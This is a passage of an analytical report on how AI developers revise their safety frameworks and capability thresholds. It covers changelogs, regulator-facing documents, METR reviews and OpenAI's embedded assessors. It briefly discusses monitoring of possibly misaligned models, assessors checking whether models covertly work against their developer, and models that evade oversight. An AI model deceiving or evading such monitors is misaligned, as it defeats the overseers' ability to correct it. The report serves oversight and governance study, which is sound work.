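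Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each material change with its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Publishing a redline would satisfy it. The EU's AI Office could start comparing versions itself without a new law, because it already receives each update from the Code's signatories.

### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document separate from their main safety framework. OpenAI (2026) announced its document on May 28 and described it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations." OpenAI designates this document, not the better-known Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53.

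This affects which revisions OpenAI must explain. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company promises to publish a changelog with "changes and justifications" within 30 days of a material update, which is somewhat more than California requires. The promise covers only updates to that document. If OpenAI finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the promise will not require a changelog unless the company also revises the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

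OpenAI might have to revise both frameworks. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, and OpenAI commits to keeping the document consistent with its policies on matters covered by the two laws. California's attorney general could also decide that the law reaches further than OpenAI's own designation. Until someone tests these points, the framework people quote from a company can be different from the one the state can enforce.

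Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* has gone through four versions since December 2025. According to Zhu, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and the latest version contains one. In the entry for March 2, 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the main policy took effect, Anthropic says it "revised risk tiers" in all four of its risk categories to match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments." Readers cannot tell from the entry whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach.

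Readers could not settle this by comparing the old tiers with the new ones, because Anthropic had withdrawn earlier versions of the document it wrote for regulators. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to check, because Anthropic keeps earlier versions online and has published redlines for most revisions.

A second document can also make it hard to tell whether a commitment has disappeared. In version 2.2 of its main policy, Anthropic said it expected its security audits to include independent checks of its threat modeling, sampling to see whether controls worked, and periodic attacks by "industry-renowned" testers. Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu found a more general counterpart in the compliance document, where Anthropic says that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed." Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the two passages,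 so someone who read only the main policy would miss the less specific promise and think Anthropic had dropped the audits.

### When the wording stays the same

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began without any edit to OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI replied that the ambiguous requirement was meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

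The framework's text cannot show when OpenAI adopted this reading, but a dated internal record could. If OpenAI's staff wrote the reading down before they rated the model, they were interpreting an unclear rule, but if they first wrote it down afterward, it would look more like an exemption for a model they already wanted to release.

A similar complaint would be harder to make under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI now uses to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI makes a general commitment to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" with measures suited to the model and its release, but no rule requires safeguards against misalignment when a model has a High cyber rating or the framework's equivalent. A critic could still argue that the safeguards were inadequate, but could not point to a specific requirement that OpenAI had skipped.

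The evidence used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can change even when the threshold's definition stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research, defined as the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

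METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest available probability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

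METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without the objection and published both.

Even 16 clear answers would have shown little, because the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." The survey would have produced the same unanimous result whether every employee privately put the chance at 40 percent or at zero. The employees also saw a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have skewed the results in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but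 it had only summaries of them.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording and offer an option such as "<1% chance." It also suggested tracking figures that might give earlier warning, such as the company's research spending and how efficient its algorithms were becoming.

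Staff judgment can be useful evidence, since people who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a saturated test misses. But a company can set a cutoff for a test score in advance, and Anthropic had no equivalent for its employees' opinions. The problem remained in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page report, observed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

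In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully applied a safeguard it had promised. Since May 2025 it had promised ASL-3 protection against biological misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on a large set of conversations with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy during those eleven months, but both versions promised ASL-3 protection, so comparing them would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic had begun publishing Risk Reports under version 3.0 of the policy, the revision in which it withdrew its promise to pause.

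### What METR found with more access

Private evidence has sometimes changed a reviewer's assessment considerably. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's claim that misaligned Anthropic models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

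The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could therefore have agreed with the rating but overestimated the safeguards. That matters because limited capability protects people only until a company trains a more capable model.

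Access also mattered in METR's November review. METR used the private report and extensive internal data to question whether the July models were still below Anthropic's research threshold.

Companies have kept some control over what reviewers publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Anthropic could veto both METR's review of the February report and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing in either, and the October reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check.

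A company's right to veto reviews can make the published ones less informative, even when it goes unused. If a company blocked the harshest of every five reviews, the other four could each be completely honest but together give too favorable a picture. METR was partly protected against this in the February review because it could say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

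### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Reviewers who see only a finished report or model may arrive too late to catch problems. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). Testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

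After the breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that would work inside the company. Their assignments and terms differ considerably, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
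|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and agreed access |
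| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. As Mowshowitz quotes the paper, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

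Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out similar conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It may request more access during the pilot and will report what OpenAI granted and refused. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including any about internal models.

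Transluce itself wrote that this was not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought the program fell short of Altman's promise but was glad OpenAI had started it with credible partners.

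All four assignments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI can detect or correct that behavior. As described, none requires the assessor to check whether OpenAI applies its capability thresholds as written, which was the issue with GPT-5.3-Codex.

More access would not fully solve that problem. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that proposals to audit AI companies put "the cart before the horse," because the companies do not make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor with every internal document could check whether Astra's safeguards met a published refusal rate, but not whether they met a "Critical standard" that OpenAI had never defined. Auditors would have to use their own judgment, and if the evidence was confidential, the public would have to trust that judgment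 instead of the company's.

The table shows which changes a careful reader could find in public documents and what a reviewer with good access could add.

| Type of change | Does public text show it? | What access would add |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for a threshold or consequence | Yes, if the earlier version is still available | The drafts and the reasons for the edit |
| Edit to a document whose earlier versions the company has withdrawn | Only as far as the changelog describes it | The earlier versions |
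| Commitment moved to another document | Only to someone who finds and compares both | Which version staff follow |
| New interpretation of unchanged words | No, unless a dispute brings it out | When staff adopted the interpretation, and for which model |
| Staff judgment in place of test scores | Only if the company reports its method | The questions, original answers and follow-up conversations |
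| More risk accepted because of a rival's release | Not necessarily | The internal advice behind the decision |
| Safeguard that was not running | No, unless the company discloses it | Records of what the safeguard covered |
| Evidence left out of a public report | At most, a notice that something is missing | The evidence, and whether it changes the conclusion |

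## Why thresholds change

Outsiders rarely see the drafts or internal advice behind a revision, but they can compare when a developer changed a threshold, which way it moved and what else was happening at the time. Developers and their critics mostly offer five explanations: models came close to the threshold, nobody could measure what the original wording described, rivals did not match the commitment, new laws set definitions and deadlines, or the developer came to understand the threat better.

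### The revisions in order

The table lists the main revisions alongside events close to them in time, which did not necessarily cause them.

| Revision | What moved | Developer's stated reason | Its own nearby test or release | Nearby rival release or revision | Nearby legal or political date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3; alternatives to pausing | Replication at that level did not need ASL-3 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | OpenAI's o1-preview, September | Veto of SB 1047, September |
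| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Research example goes from 3X to 2x; two thresholds dropped | Given for only one dropped threshold | Gemini 2.0 Pro, a day later | Meta's first framework, a day earlier | Paris AI summit, the next week |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed; judgment replaces a second risk score | Stronger models will need planned safeguards | GPT-4.1 and o3, the same week | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | EU Code still in draft |
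| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | OpenAI's o3, April | EU duties for general-purpose models, August |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | 2x deleted; rivals' safeguards count in releases; manipulation added | "Sharpened" definitions | Gemini 3 Pro, November | GPT-5, August | Signing of SB 53, a week later |
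| xAI, December 2025 | California's figures replace xAI's | No account; the text cites SB 53 | Grok 4.1, November | Gemini 3 Pro, November | SB 53 in force, January 1 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause withdrawn; thresholds rewritten | Rivals, ambiguous tests and slow governments | Assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks earlier | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February | SB 53 in force since January |
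| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier warning levels; stronger security | Some risks appear below the critical levels | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Meta's revision, April | EU enforcement powers, August |
| Meta, April 2026 | Flat release ban dropped; more models can count as critical | None for the ban | None stated | Google 3.1, April | EU enforcement powers, August |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons: less harm needed, more ability needed | Closer match to the threat | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two weeks later | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | EU enforcement powers, August |
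| xAI, June 2026 | Numerical limits removed | No account; the text cites the EU Code | None stated | Mythos 5, June | EU enforcement powers, August |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Research must also double the fastest past pace | Offsetting a slowdown is not runaway progress | Mid-July models close to the threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | EU enforcement powers, August |

Many of these revisions came within weeks of one of the company's own releases, but many randomly chosen dates would too. If a company releases a major model every eight weeks, no day is more than four weeks from a release, and 29 percent of days are within eight days of one. The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 revision is harder to attribute to chance, because it came eight days before a one-time event, when the company first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard.

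### Testing the five explanations

| Explanation | Predicted timing | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Models came close, so the threshold became costly | Around a test result near that threshold | Looser, for that threshold or its consequence |
| Nobody could measure the original wording | After staff tried to apply it | Either way, but easier to check |
| Rivals did not match the commitment | After a rival advances with weaker safeguards | Looser consequences, same capability definition |
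| Laws set definitions and deadlines | Shortly before a legal duty begins | Toward the legal text, whether stricter or looser |
| Understanding of the threat improved | After a particular study, test or incident | Either way, on the point the finding concerns |

The cost of compliance could explain several of Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Opus 4, and it dropped its entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that it could no longer easily rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Cost could also explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework when its models were one level below the release limit, the kind of timing that worried Miranda Bogen.

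Other thresholds did not change as models approached them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, but it left its High biological threshold for novices roughly unchanged. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its future models to pose a higher risk of helping people make bioweapons. OpenAI had also made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach in 2025, and it applied that threshold to Astra without changing the wording. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the resulting delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

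OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on models with safeguards, and Anthropic kept rewriting its research threshold, because the capabilities were hard to measure. Anthropic said that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." This explanation fits the changes at Google and xAI less well, because a threshold dropped for being hard to measure should be replaced by one that is easier to check. Google deleted its multiplier without adding another measure, and xAI removed a limit on lying that outsiders had already been able to catch it breaking. xAI may have decided that the benchmark behind the limit measured the wrong thing, as a critic had argued, but then it would naturally have switched to a better benchmark.

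Anthropic's main explanation for version 3.0 is competition with other developers, which fits both what the company kept and what it dropped. It kept its ASL-3 protections, and noted in its announcement that some other companies had built similar filters for biological weapons. It turned security against state-level attackers, which it did not think it could achieve alone, into a recommendation for the industry. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic acknowledged that it was preparing for a race that had not yet forced it to make the change. Similarly, when OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025, it did not name any company that had already released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

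Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure" governed OpenAI's decisions more than safety did. The Decoder noted that the 2025 revision closely followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Shorter reviews are consistent with pressure to release models quickly, but they don't explain why OpenAI changed any particular threshold. Rivals can also raise one another's standards. OpenAI says in its framework that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

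The law's clearest effect was on xAI, which adopted California's figures in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the draft EU Code had also made testing for related risks voluntary. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators. The EU Code is the more likely source of that change, because California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. The law explains little about the main frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies put their legal definitions in separate documents.

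Developers have loosened some rules and tightened others because their understanding improved. For example, Anthropic loosened its rule on self-replication, and Google tightened its rules for models that can evade oversight. Other changes might also reflect learning, but the developers have not said what they learned. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from version 3.0 of its framework without explanation, and suggested that the company may have come to see these weapons as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

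Most of the changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data weakened them. If the first frameworks were deliberately overcautious, learning could explain this pattern. Cost and rivalry could also explain it, so the overall direction of the changes doesn't show why developers made them.

### Three ways to allow for rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all take competitors into account, but they differ on what must happen first and how far protection can fall.

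| | OpenAI's rival clause | Google's marginal-risk provision | Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A confirmed rival system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | A public model with similar capability and weaker protection | Nothing; the stronger measures are recommendations from the start |
| What it affects | Required safeguards for that capability | Safeguards against misuse at release, and security | Measures beyond Anthropic's own plan |
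| Lower limit | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful increase in overall risk | Whatever risk Google judges acceptable; matching others' security can be enough | ASL-3 protection for chemical and biological weapons |
| What the public learns | OpenAI must announce the adjustment | No announcement promised | Risk Reports must address gaps between current and recommended measures |

Google lists other companies' safeguards as a factor in assessing its own safeguards against misuse, but not in assessing the safeguards that apply at its research thresholds. This makes sense, because someone planning an attack can switch to another company's model, while a misaligned model working inside Google can do damage there regardless of what competitors have released.

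Google can lower the security it recommends at any critical threshold. It considers these recommendations "of limited social utility" unless all leading developers follow them, because a thief could steal a similar model from the company with the weakest security.

Competition could also strengthen safeguards, because Anthropic has promised to try to match competitors' safeguards when they are better than its own. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to copy this promise because it supports a "race to the top."

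### How two companies can lower each other's standards

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival should stop a race to the bottom. If two companies made the same promise and measured safeguards in the same way, the company with stronger safeguards could weaken them toward the other's level, but the other could not then weaken its own. The promise is much weaker if each company uses its own tests.

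Suppose companies A and B each block 95 percent of harmful requests on their own tests. Each has fixed the weaknesses its own testers found, so its safeguards do better on those tests than on anyone else's. When either company tests the other's model, it measures a score 5 points lower than the other company reports. Both have a clause that lets them weaken their safeguards until they score 1 point above the rival.

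| Step | What the company finds | What it does | Harmful requests it now lets through, by its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Each scores itself at 95 percent | Nothing | 5 percent |
| 1 | A scores B at 90 percent | A lowers its safeguards to 91 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 | B scores A at 86 percent | B lowers its safeguards to 87 percent | 13 percent |
| 3 | A scores B at 82 percent | A lowers its safeguards to 83 percent | 17 percent |
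| 4 | B scores A at 78 percent | B lowers its safeguards to 79 percent | 21 percent |

At every step, the company can truthfully say it is more protective than its rival. It can also call its latest change small, although both companies now let through more than three times as many harmful requests as at the start. Public announcements would reveal the decline in protection, but each one could also give the other company a reason for its next reduction.

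A shared test would prevent this slide. Both companies would start with equal scores, so neither could claim that the other was less careful. A fixed minimum would also limit it. If neither company could go below 90 percent, A could move to 91, but B could not follow it down to 87. Companies could also measure any increase in overall risk from the starting point instead of from the previous step. OpenAI's clause forbids a meaningful increase but does not specify the point of comparison.

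Companies would need to agree on a shared test, or a government would have to impose one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI recently made a similar proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org. They want all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds, and argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own argument points toward regulation, and that the company should do more to promote it.

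### Why timing cannot separate learning from convenience

A threshold can look clear for years because nobody has had to apply it. When a model comes close to it, staff have to decide what the words mean, and they may find that the definition is vague or covers the wrong cases. That is also when crossing the threshold could first hold up a release or require expensive safeguards. A company fixing a real flaw and a company trying to avoid those consequences would therefore revise the text at about the same time.

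The timing of a revision may be only weak evidence of why a company made it. Suppose learning and convenience are equally likely reasons. Perhaps 80 percent of revisions made because a company learned something come soon after a result near the threshold, compared with perhaps 90 percent of those made for convenience. Given these figures, seeing that a revision has this timing raises the chance that it was made for convenience only from 50 to 53 percent.

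Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold illustrates the problem. Whether offsetting a slowdown would count as crossing the threshold hardly mattered until AI tools could make a large difference to research. By then, deciding that it did might have brought requirements for external review and, in some cases, delay. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met even the stricter version. This is some evidence that it didn't make the change for convenience, since the change had postponed the result by four months at most.

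A change that a company proposed before it knew the relevant test results would be stronger evidence. OpenAI (2025) announced on February 7 that it would update its framework, two months before it published the new version. The announcement shows that OpenAI was already planning a revision, but only dated drafts of the thresholds could show whether test results influenced the wording. Anthropic said that it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels that worried it. This makes it less likely that a particular release drove the change, but Anthropic could already foresee how expensive it would be to meet those levels.

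OpenAI can still provide better evidence when it rewrites its framework. Its models have already reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so any change to that threshold will come after the results. For any Critical threshold its models have not reached, OpenAI could publish the proposed wording before it tests its next model.

A company could also ask reviewers with no stake in a release to compare the old and new definitions. It could give them a set of hypothetical models, without revealing how its real models had scored, and ask which definition better identified the dangerous ones. If they preferred the new wording, commercial interests would be a less likely explanation for the change. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors provide some independence through conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the company has asked these assessors to study models and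 safeguards, not proposed changes to thresholds.

The most persuasive evidence that a company revised a threshold because of something it learned, rather than for convenience, would be that it tightened a threshold its next model was about to cross. Suppose 30 percent of revisions based on learning do this, compared with 3 percent of those made for convenience. A reader who had considered the two explanations equally likely would then put the probability of learning at 91 percent after seeing one such revision.

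None of the revisions in the table is a clear example. Google's April 2026 revision may come closest, because it raised the recommended security for three thresholds. Its significance depends on whether Google then expected a Gemini model to reach one of them soon. Anthropic lowered the minimum harm in its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, but it also raised the capability a model needs to meet that threshold.

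Decisions to delay particular models are relevant too, even when the framework's text stays the same. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28, when it had put new security requirements in place. A month later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributed the delay to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put releases first, but they don't explain why it changed its thresholds in 2025.
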